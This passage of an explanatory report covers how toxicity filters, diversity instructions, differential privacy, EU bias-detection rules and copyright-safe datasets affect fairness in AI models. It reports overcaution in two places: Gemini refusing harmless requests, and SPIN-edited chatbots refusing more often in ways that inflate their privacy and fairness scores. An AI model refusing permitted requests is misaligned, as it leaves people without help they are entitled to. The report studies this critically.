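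The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (about 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21%). The deleted pages were therefore more than three times as long as the others on average. A single listed word is enough to delete a page, and a long page is more likely to contain one, whatever its subject. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by similarity, the mostly sexual groups contained only 31% of them. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

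The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. These rates are approximate because a program trained on tweets assigned each page to a dialect. Most of the shortage of African American English came from what was on the web in the first place, or from earlier steps such as language detection. The figures imply that the dialect made up only about 0.11% of the pages before the list was applied and 0.07% afterwards.

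Some of the deletions were correct by the developers' own standard. In a sample of deleted pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless, so most were sexual or offensive. But a word list can't separate harmless pages from offensive ones, and it misses insults that contain no listed word. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists on web data.

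### Detoxifying a trained model

A developer can instead leave the data unchanged and make the trained model less abusive. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One fine-tuned the model on polite comments, two steered its choice of words as it wrote, and the last generated ten answers and kept the least toxic.

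They measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets written in English associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

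With the other steering method, GeDi, they also varied the treatment's strength, using pairs of tweets that expressed the same thing in the two dialects. The untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English, and under the strongest treatment it was almost 400 times as high. Few developers would release a model treated that strongly, but for every method that allowed this comparison, the gap grew as the treatment became stronger. People who compared the treated and untreated models' continuations of 100 tweets also found that quality dropped more for African American English. The treated models tended to change the subject.

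All four methods relied on the same collection of comments labelled as toxic or harmless, so their similar side effects are weak evidence that the conflict is built in. Earlier research had found that labellers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and that many genuinely abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A model trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity terms as signs of abuse. The side effects therefore had a shared cause, which better labels could reduce. Xu and colleagues suggest this remedy but did not test it, and they warn that careful labelling costs more.

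### Text filters in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies suggest that the problem persists, though its size depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples from a 2024 copy of the web and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A toxicity classifier used for a newer dataset, Dolma, removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Among Western women, these filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, so some of the difference reflects what the filters were designed to remove.

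These differences barely change the overall balance. Women accounted for about 21.5% of all mentions before the word list was applied and 21.2% afterwards. As with dialects in C4, the filter slightly worsens an existing shortage.

Quality filters, which keep text resembling a trusted source, had the opposite effect and removed more men than women, but they were poor at removing abuse. A filter modelled on web pages that Reddit users had recommended deleted 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Replacing a toxicity filter with a quality filter would therefore reduce one bias but give up much of the protection against harmful text.

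A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are separate models that check requests and answers while a chatbot is in use. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. For Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba, the rates were 68.3% and 43.6%. All three guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. When someone asks about a topic that a filter has already made rarer in the training data, a guardrail may therefore block the request or the answer.

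These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean the word list would delete three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Results also varied widely between filters. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. C4's list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%.

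Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower. The students also found cases that no filter could settle, such as advertisements for sex work. They wanted to remove some because the ads treated women as commodities, and to keep others because removal would make sex workers invisible.

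The four filters provided little protection against other harms. Meta's guardrail Llama Guard still rated as unsafe some of the sentences that none of them had flagged. About a third of its warnings concerned private information and another third intellectual property, neither of which the filters were designed to detect. A developer who relies on them to clean a dataset can therefore lose text about minorities and still keep people's personal details.

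### Diversity instructions and false history

Developers of image generators have also tried to correct stereotypes without changing the training data. In July 2022, OpenAI added a technique to DALL·E 2 that took effect when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving a race or gender. Users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The company did not publish the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

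In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites the user's request and may add details about the people in it. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to things that were not human. OpenAI also scored several ways of rewriting requests on how well they followed the company's guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8 and improved instructions 64.0. Passing the result through a second language model raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, partly because the extra step would have slowed the product down. The weaker bias fix probably used less computing as well.

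In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini app drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google suspended the image tool within weeks of its launch (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as particular historical settings. Gemini had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

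The first failure replaced a stereotype with a factual error. Historically inaccurate images mainly make the tool less useful, but they can also cause representational harm if they show members of a persecuted group among their persecutors. The refusals are a clearer case of bias, because Gemini appeared to treat requests about one group differently from requests about others.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) later measured the factual errors in other models in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group that took part in it. A language model proposed the cases and used Wikipedia to label who was really there. People checked 130 of the labels and found about 93% correct. Another program then classified the faces in the generated pictures.

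One of their scores measures how many of seven racial categories a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone in the real group was white, a picture showing white, Black and East Asian people scores 5 out of 7. DALL·E 3 averaged 64.9% with an ordinary prompt, and adding either of two diversity instructions lowered this to about 56.5%. Stable Diffusion, an open image model, fell from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other. The pictures were often wrong even with ordinary prompts, and the diversity instructions added to the errors. Some of the measured errors probably come from mistakes by the face classifier.

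Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up who had taken part in the event and add this to the image request. DALL·E 3's score rose to between 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than with no diversity instruction. Asking the language model only to reason before the picture was drawn brought the score back to between 62.9% and 64.8%. The conflict between diversity and historical accuracy therefore came mostly from using one instruction for every request. But the test included only historical groups, so it didn't measure whether the lookup would keep pictures of modern firefighters as diverse as before.

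### Which side effects developers have repaired

Researchers have measured the effect of a repair for both the skew from DALL·E 2's filter and the false history caused by diversity instructions. Each repair kept the original fix and added a step to correct its side effect. OpenAI had to calculate the weights only once, before training, whereas a historical lookup takes extra time and computing for every image request. Products have nonetheless moved toward lookups. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the "thinking mode" can search the web to research a simple prompt before it produces an image.

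Google's immediate remedy was much more disruptive for users, because it switched off all pictures of people while the company worked on a better fix. For text, developers can avoid the damage from word lists by not using them, but then they need another way to limit abuse. The studies of newer filters and guardrails found no system that both removed abuse reliably and treated every group alike.

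It has also become harder for outsiders to check whether filters introduce bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that many recent ones describe their filters only vaguely or not at all. Reporting on image generators has a similar gap. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) states that safety classifiers still help to filter the training data. It gives test results for nine categories of unsafe content, including sexual images, hate and violence, but none for how often the model draws women or members of minorities. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these results whether the filters still cause the kind of skew that OpenAI measured in 2022.

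## Whether privacy protection and fairness work against each other

Differential privacy is the strongest general protection against memorization, but it tends to make a model less accurate for small groups. The evidence for this is solid for classifiers and mixed for generative models. Work on fairness can also threaten privacy, because developers usually need sensitive information about who belongs to a minority to find out whether a model treats minorities badly. This conflict is partly a legal question, and the European Union changed its rules on it in July 2026.

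### How differentially private training works

In (ε, δ)-differential privacy, ε limits how much one record can change the resulting model, and δ allows for rare failures. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. With δ = 1/n, a procedure that picked a person at random and published their record would satisfy the definition.

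Developers usually meet the guarantee by changing the training step:

1. Draw a random batch of b examples.
2. For each example separately, calculate its gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example.
3. Clip the gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation z × C, and divide by b.
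5. Change the weights slightly in the resulting direction.

In symbols, if gᵢ is the gradient of example i, the averaged gradient is

(1/b) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

Clipping prevents any single example from moving the total by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Each training step still reveals a little about the data, so the developer adds up the privacy loss and stops training when it reaches a chosen limit, called the privacy budget.

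### Why a small group loses more

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch has 98 photographs of a common group and 2 of a rare one. The gradients have length 2 for the common group, on which the model does fairly well, and length 10 for the rare group, on which it does badly. For simplicity, suppose also that all photographs of a group would change the weights in the same way, and that the changes for the two groups are unrelated. The developer sets C = 1 and z = 2.

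| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Total gradient without privacy | 98 × 2 = 196 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Total after clipping | 98 × 1 = 98 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Typical size of the noise | 2 | 2 |
| Total relative to noise | 49 | 1 |

Clipping removes half of the common group's influence and 90% of the rare group's. The noise then hardly affects what the model learns about the common group, but in about one training step in six it is large enough to move the model in the wrong direction on the rare group.

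Raising the limit does not solve the problem. With C = 10, the developer clips nothing and the rare group's total returns to 20, but the noise also rises to 20. At any limit, the ratio of a group's total to the noise can't exceed the number of its examples in the batch divided by z, which here is 2/2 = 1. A batch of 1,000 with the same proportions would contain 20 photographs of the rare group and raise that maximum to 10. But training would also draw on each person's record more often, which uses up the privacy budget faster.

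### The first demonstration

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first showed this effect in trained networks. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and cut the number of eights from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognized 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. A model trained with differential privacy (ε = 6.23) recognized 77% of the eights and 98% of the twos, so almost all the loss of accuracy was on the rare digit.

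They then tried clipping and noise separately, and accuracy on the eights was 93% in both cases. With noise alone, the gradients for the eights were large enough to outweigh the noise, and with clipping alone, the gradients were small but still pointed in the right direction. Accuracy dropped sharply only when the two were combined, which the privacy guarantee requires. Longer training didn't narrow the gap, and with only 50 eights the model could not learn the digit at all while ε stayed below 10.

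The training method seems responsible for much of this loss, and a better private method might avoid it. Feldman's theorem probably does not make the loss unavoidable, because it concerns examples with few others like them, and 500 eights are enough for a model to learn what an eight looks like. The definition of differential privacy does not require the loss either, because its limit on the combined influence of 500 records is too loose to matter.

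Larger tasks gave similar results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. A model that judged whether tweets were positive or negative lost more accuracy on African American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 training tweets. (To make the task learnable, the researchers had added an emoji that gave a strong hint to 90% of the tweets, so the size of that drop says little about ordinary text.)

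A group's size only partly determines how much accuracy the private model loses on it. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, reptiles were fairly rare, but the private model still classified them well. Accuracy generally fell most for groups that the ordinary model already classified poorly.

A developer who wants to repair the damage can't simply give rare examples extra weight, as OpenAI did after filtering DALL·E 2's data. In private training, an example that counts four times can move the total by more than the noise is designed to hide. Private training also took roughly 13 times as much computing time in this experiment. Thirty passes through the plant and animal photographs took 8 hours without privacy and about four days with it, because the computer had to handle each example's gradient separately. Newer software may have reduced this difference.

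### Language models

The 2019 experiments included one small language model, which was trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts by 80,000 users. The private version relied more on the most popular words. It was less accurate than the ordinary version for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for those with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with very small ones. The last result is mostly an artefact, because those users wrote largely in emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that is easy to predict.

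Later studies mostly applied privacy during fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than training a large model privately from the start. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Yue and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on business reviews. Without differential privacy, the model reproduced secret phrases that the team had planted in the data 80% of the time. Adding differential privacy changed the largest model's accuracy on later tasks by only 0.008%. Privacy protection can therefore have very little effect on average accuracy, but an average doesn't show losses in small groups.

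Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* that fine-tuning with differential privacy can increase bias against protected groups. The private models were worse at telling positive from negative examples when a text concerned one of these groups. The size of the effect depended on the dataset and the strength of the privacy protection.

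The best evidence on models trained privately from the start points partly in the other direction. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested VaultGemma-1B, a Google model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy at ε = 2. When they wrote, it was the only publicly available large language model whose entire initial training used differential privacy. They compared it with two Gemma models trained without differential privacy, one the same size from a newer family and one twice as large from the same family.

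Several tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and an alternative. The score is the percentage of cases in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1B (private) | Gemma 3, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
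| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma had the weakest preference for stereotypes in the first four tests. In WinoBias, a model must decide whether a pronoun refers to, for instance, a doctor or a nurse. In type 1 sentences, it can use only its knowledge of the world, including stereotypes about jobs, while in type 2 the grammar determines the answer. Private training made a difference only in type 1, which fits Tenorio and colleagues' explanation that it weakens learned associations between groups and stereotypes.

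The improvement did not carry over reliably to text the models generated. In one set of prompts, the gap in how favourably the text described men and women averaged 0.75 percentage points for VaultGemma, compared with 5.36 and 3.98 for the other two models. In another set, the gap in emotional tone was 2.15 points for VaultGemma but only about 0.4 for the others. VaultGemma generated somewhat less abusive text overall.

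Tenorio and colleagues found no clear effect when the models answered questions or predicted people's incomes, but these results are uninformative. A model that guesses will look unbiased, and VaultGemma answered 31 to 36% of the three-option questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

Testing only one private model also makes it hard to separate the effect of privacy protection from that of general ability. On both parts of StereoSet, ranking the models by how stereotyped they are gives the same order as ranking them by how well they tell a sensible sentence from an irrelevant one. VaultGemma may have picked up fewer stereotypes because it learned less overall.

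These results don't contradict the earlier experiments, which measured accuracy for small groups rather than stereotyping. Tenorio and colleagues did not test whether VaultGemma understands minority dialects worse than an ordinary model does, so it is still unclear whether its privacy protection reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others.

### Hospitals that train a model together

Federated learning lets several institutions train one model without sharing their data. Each participant, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), Wasif, Chen and colleagues simulated this with 50 participants and four datasets, including 4,320 brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease. They defined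 fairness as the model working about equally well for every participant, not for every ethnic group.

Stanford HAI reports that stronger differential privacy reduced accuracy on the Alzheimer's scans by 14.8 percentage points, and that missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. The noise affected large hospitals less because they had more examples to average over, as in the calculation for the rare group above.

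Wasif and colleagues also tested two methods that use encryption instead of noise. Homomorphic encryption lets the server combine the hospitals' changes without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation splits each change into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Both kept fairness steadier than differential privacy did, but Stanford HAI reports that they needed two to three times as much computing power. Both methods hide each hospital's contribution during training, but neither limits what the finished model memorizes about a patient. A developer who plans to publish the weights may therefore still need differential privacy.

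The study also examined how a fairness fix affects privacy. The fix multiplied each hospital's update by the hospital's current error raised to a power q. A hospital with twice another's error counts twice as much when q = 1 and 32 times as much when q = 5. As q rose, attackers found it easier to tell whose records were in the training data, especially when the developer relied on differential privacy. With encryption, it became only slightly easier. This agrees with CrossRiskEval, in which fairness fixes worsened privacy much more often than privacy fixes worsened fairness.

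Adding noise more carefully could reduce the loss of accuracy. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), a dissertation on Alzheimer's scans, found that adapting the noise during training gave markedly better accuracy than using a fixed amount. But it did not fully work out the privacy guarantee or test the model against attacks, so some of the gain may come from weaker privacy protection.

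These medical models labelled scans as showing the disease or not. A generative model may spread the loss differently.

### Fine-tuning a chatbot for privacy

A chatbot can also protect privacy by refusing to reveal personal information. Qian and colleagues found that training models on such refusals made them less fair. They then added an equal number of fairness examples, but fairness still fell in all four models they tested. The table compares this training with SPIN, their method of switching off selected weights. It gives the share of test questions each model handled appropriately, with fairness first and privacy second.

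| Model | Original | After full fine-tuning | After SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.63 / 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.44 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.84 |

The first three models look like cases of conflict, since privacy rose as fairness fell. In Llama2, fine-tuning lowered both scores, which suggests that it also did general damage. Fairness dropped even though half the training examples taught it, which also suggests a cause other than conflict. The examples may have been poor or the training too disruptive. A method that adjusts the model's internal signals instead of its weights did even worse, cutting Llama2's scores to 0.39 and 0.36. A control like the maths training that Meng and colleagues used would help to distinguish general damage from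 conflict.

SPIN first estimates how much each of a model's weights matters for fairness. Using a set of questions and answers about fairness, it multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight, and averages the absolute values. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. SPIN repeats the calculation for privacy and lists the highest-scoring weights for each. It then sets the weights on both lists to zero, except those that matter for general ability. On Qwen2, this worked best when each list held about 7,000 of the model's 7 billion weights. Setting random weights to zero did not reliably help.

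SPIN scored better than fine-tuning on both privacy and fairness for Qwen2 and Llama2. For Mistral and Vicuna, fine-tuning gave better privacy, so a developer would have to choose between a more private model and a fairer one.

Part of SPIN's gain may come from general caution. The altered model used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often on both subjects, and a refusal can count as a good answer to either kind of question. Its average score on tests of general ability barely changed, but those tests do not measure whether it now refuses harmless requests. The privacy score also does not measure what the model has memorized, so SPIN is not a substitute for differential privacy.

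### Why bias tests need sensitive data

A company can't compare how well its product works for Muslims and Christians, or for gay and straight people, unless it knows which people in the test belong to which group. Software can infer group membership from names or faces, but it is inaccurate for some groups, and the inferences are also sensitive information.

Small groups are again the hardest case. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a model's error rate for a group that makes up 1% of users. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of 200 members gives an estimate accurate to within about 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Finding 200 members through random sampling would mean asking roughly 20,000 people for their religion or sexual orientation, about 19,800 of whom would not belong to the group.

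The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not special categories, so a developer can usually test for gender and age bias under the ordinary rules.

### The EU's exception for bias detection

The AI Act of 2024 created an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not cover most general-purpose chatbots and image generators. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, widened the exception when it became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

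The rule now stands in a new Article 4a, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives in full. Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
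- The provider restricts re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
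- The provider records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

A second paragraph extends the permission, on the same conditions, to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The paragraph states that it creates no duty to look for bias.

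Data-protection authorities were wary of the change. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on the proposal, and an article on Mondaq lists the bias exception among their key concerns. They supported making the AI Act easier to apply, but said this must not lower the protection of personal data. The digital-rights group EDRi was still critical in June, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says that the final package "weakens or complicates safeguards" in several areas, including this one.

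The main worry is that an exception for a few dangerous systems has become available to almost any company that uses AI. A file that links people to their religion or sexual orientation can do serious harm if someone steals it, and the company is the first to judge whether it needs such a file.

Lawmakers replied that bias can arise in any system and at any stage. The regulation's preamble cites tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services. It calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, and notes that the wider exception carries the same safeguards as the old one. Another Mondaq article reports that Parliament and the member states supported the new legal basis but still had to agree on the safeguards. According to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the final deal allows the processing only where strictly necessary.

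The strict conditions may also make bias harder to monitor. If a company deletes its test data after correcting a bias, it can't use that data to check whether a later privacy fix or a smaller version of the model has brought the bias back. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties also keeps the data from independent auditors. A company might get around this by running an auditor's test on its own machines and releasing only the totals, but the auditor would have to trust that the data was genuine.

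If the company corrects the bias by training on the sensitive records, the model may also memorize some of them, and deleting the file would not remove what it memorized. Differential privacy would limit this memorization, but it would also weaken the influence of the examples the company added to help a small group.

The wider law may change again, because a separate proposal on data and privacy rules was still going through the legislative process in July 2026 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

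### Asking people for their consent

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by asking people for their pictures and personal details. Explicit consent is a separate exception under the GDPR, so a developer who has it does not need to rely on Article 4a.

Photographs that people have already put online are a poor substitute. In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, about a million photographs from the website Flickr, to help researchers make face recognition less biased. NBC News reported two months later that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use, and lawsuits followed under an Illinois law on biometric data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took their lighter-skinned faces from the same collection.

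Sony AI used a slower method to build its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in November 2025. The benchmark contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid, gave consent and can withdraw. They also described their own characteristics, so testers do not have to guess anyone's ancestry or gender from a face.

This is enough for many tests but far too little to train an image generator. MONET, the filtered dataset described earlier, has 103.8 million images, about 10,000 times as many. If recruiting, paying and checking participants cost $10 per image, collecting a dataset of that size with consent would cost about $1 billion. Few universities or small companies could pay that. Low fees would mostly attract people who need the money, which would make the dataset less representative and their consent less voluntary.

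A cheaper approach is to use consented pictures only where they are most needed. A developer could train a model privately on a large dataset, then fine-tune it on a few thousand varied examples from groups the model serves badly. Fine-tuning would not reuse the large dataset, so it could not weaken the differential privacy guarantee for the people in it. The volunteers who supplied the new examples would have less protection, because the model would learn from their pictures without added noise, and the developer would need to tell them this before they agreed.

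## Whether avoiding copyrighted work worsens bias or privacy

A developer can avoid many copyright disputes by training only on works whose copyright has expired and on openly licensed works, which anyone may use, modify and share. Some legal scholars argue that this makes models more biased, because the works that are safe to copy are often old or come from a narrow group of people. Several teams have built large collections of such works and shown that models can learn well from them, but there is very little evidence about whether those models are more biased. The conflict between copyright and privacy is better documented. In a copyright case, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted, and later to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations.

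### The case against legally safe data

Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argued that fear of lawsuits pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data". This is material that they can get easily and with little legal risk, even though it represents people badly. (The same scholar later proposed FAIRR, the method for lawyers described earlier.)

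One example is the 1.6 million Enron e-mails that a US regulator put online in 2003. Many are still under copyright, but former employees are very unlikely to sue. Developers have used them to teach programs how people write, although the people who wrote them all worked for one Texas energy company that collapsed during a fraud investigation. The e-mails also pose a privacy problem because they contain the real addresses that Meng and colleagues used to test leakage.

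Old books are even safer to train on, because their copyrights have expired. In 2018, most works in the American public domain dated from before 1923, when publishers printed few books by women or by Black or gay authors. Levendowski imagines a teenager asking an AI assistant whether she might be queer. An assistant trained only on such books would have been trained on text that used "queer" to mean "strange" or as an insult, and could not give her a useful answer.

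Wikipedia is modern and its licence permits copying, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women, though a later analysis put the figure at about 16%. When Levendowski wrote, the English article on the American football player Rob Gronkowski was nearly 4,000 words long, while Stanleyetta Titus, the first woman admitted to the New York bar, had no article.

Levendowski adds that large companies can get around the problem in ways that a small newcomer trying to build a fairer model cannot. Facebook collects text and pictures from its own users, and IBM got medical data through a $50 million research partnership. Levendowski proposes treating training as fair use, so that anyone could train models on copyrighted work. *Fair Learning*, a law review article, similarly argues that broad access to training data would make AI systems "better, safer, and fairer".

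These examples show that legally safe data can be skewed, but not that it is more skewed than the data developers would otherwise use. Levendowski's opening example is word2vec, a Google tool that learned the meanings of words from news articles and associated men with programming and women with homemaking. Google had licensing agreements with news agencies, so using the articles carried little legal risk. But the articles were also modern, professionally written and largely under copyright. The ordinary web has gaps too, such as a shortage of African American English.

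Many authors would reject the argument even if it were correct. The statement that thousands of them signed in 2024 implies that developers should get their consent and pay them, whatever the effect on the model. If a model needs the work of living Black or gay writers to treat people fairly, that work is valuable, and taking it without payment would make the groups that AI has served badly bear the cost of improving it.

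The practical objection to licensing copyrighted work is its cost. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites a study estimating that paying the people who wrote a model's training data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. But a developer worried about bias could pay only for work from the groups that free sources leave out, which would cost much less.

### Old texts and modern toxicity filters

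Common Corpus, a large dataset released in 2024, consisted mostly of public-domain books and periodicals. Most of its texts dated from the 18th and 19th centuries. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) examined how to remove racist, sexist and violent material from it.

Existing toxicity filters worked badly on old public domain texts because they were trained on modern web pages. One classifier gave higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors also made the old texts harder to filter. Word lists failed too. In one collection of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" appeared often and always referred to a female dog or another animal. Losing harmless pages is a bigger problem for a developer limited to the public domain, who has much less text to spare than one who can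 use the whole web.

Arnett and colleagues built a classifier for old texts, called Celadon. They first scored a few passages by hand, from 0 to 3, on five kinds of harm: prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence. They then wrote instructions that got Meta's Llama 3.1 to give similar scores, and used it to score 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages. Apart from violence, each kind of harm generally appeared in fewer than 5% of passages. Only 0 to 3% received the highest score for any one kind.

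Celadon learned from about 640,000 of these passages and can process 100,000 in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama on the same processor. Its accuracy on unseen passages, measured by agreement with Llama rather than with people, ranged from 80% for violence to 98.5% for disability. However, about 98% of the training passages had a score of 0 for disability, so a program that always answered "0" would do almost as well. After correcting for this, accuracy was 70 to 75% for all five categories.

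The remedy depends on a passage's total score:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the passage unchanged |
| 3 from a single category, or 4 to 6 | Add a written warning that explains the problem |
| 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite the passage without the prejudice |

This keeps most of the historical record, but adding up the scores means that a passage with several moderate problems can get stricter treatment than a passage with one severe problem. For example, a passage that openly promotes hatred of one race but is otherwise unobjectionable scores 3 and gets only a warning, while Llama rewrites a passage with moderate scores in four categories because they total 8.

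Rewriting training text with a language model may also bring back the copyright problem. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text written by language models from their collection because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The same uncertainty applies to a corpus partly rewritten by Llama.

The study measured how filters perform on old texts, and it supports Levendowski's claim that public-domain material needs special care. It did not train a language model on the filtered and unfiltered texts, so it can't show whether the warnings and rewriting reduce bias. It also did not score a sample of modern web pages in the same way, so the low rates of prejudice it found don't show whether old books contain more or less prejudice than the web.

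### The Common Pile

Kandpal and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 openly licensed or public-domain sources. The sources include research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, textbooks, online forums and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Much of the text is recent, so openly licensed text doesn't have to be old.

The licences were often hard to verify. People sometimes repost someone else's work under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering", so the team left out several popular datasets. For web pages, the team searched for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only a photograph and not the article around it.

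To compare the datasets fairly, the team trained a small model with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier open collections, including Common Corpus, on every test. It also beat a model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, on two tests of school and academic knowledge. The FineWeb model did better on most of the other tests, especially those of everyday common sense.

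The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests and was particularly good at programming. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the newest model in the comparison, beat both on most tests, but it had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. The results show that open text can match unlicensed text at the scale of 2023, but not at the scale developers used by 2025.

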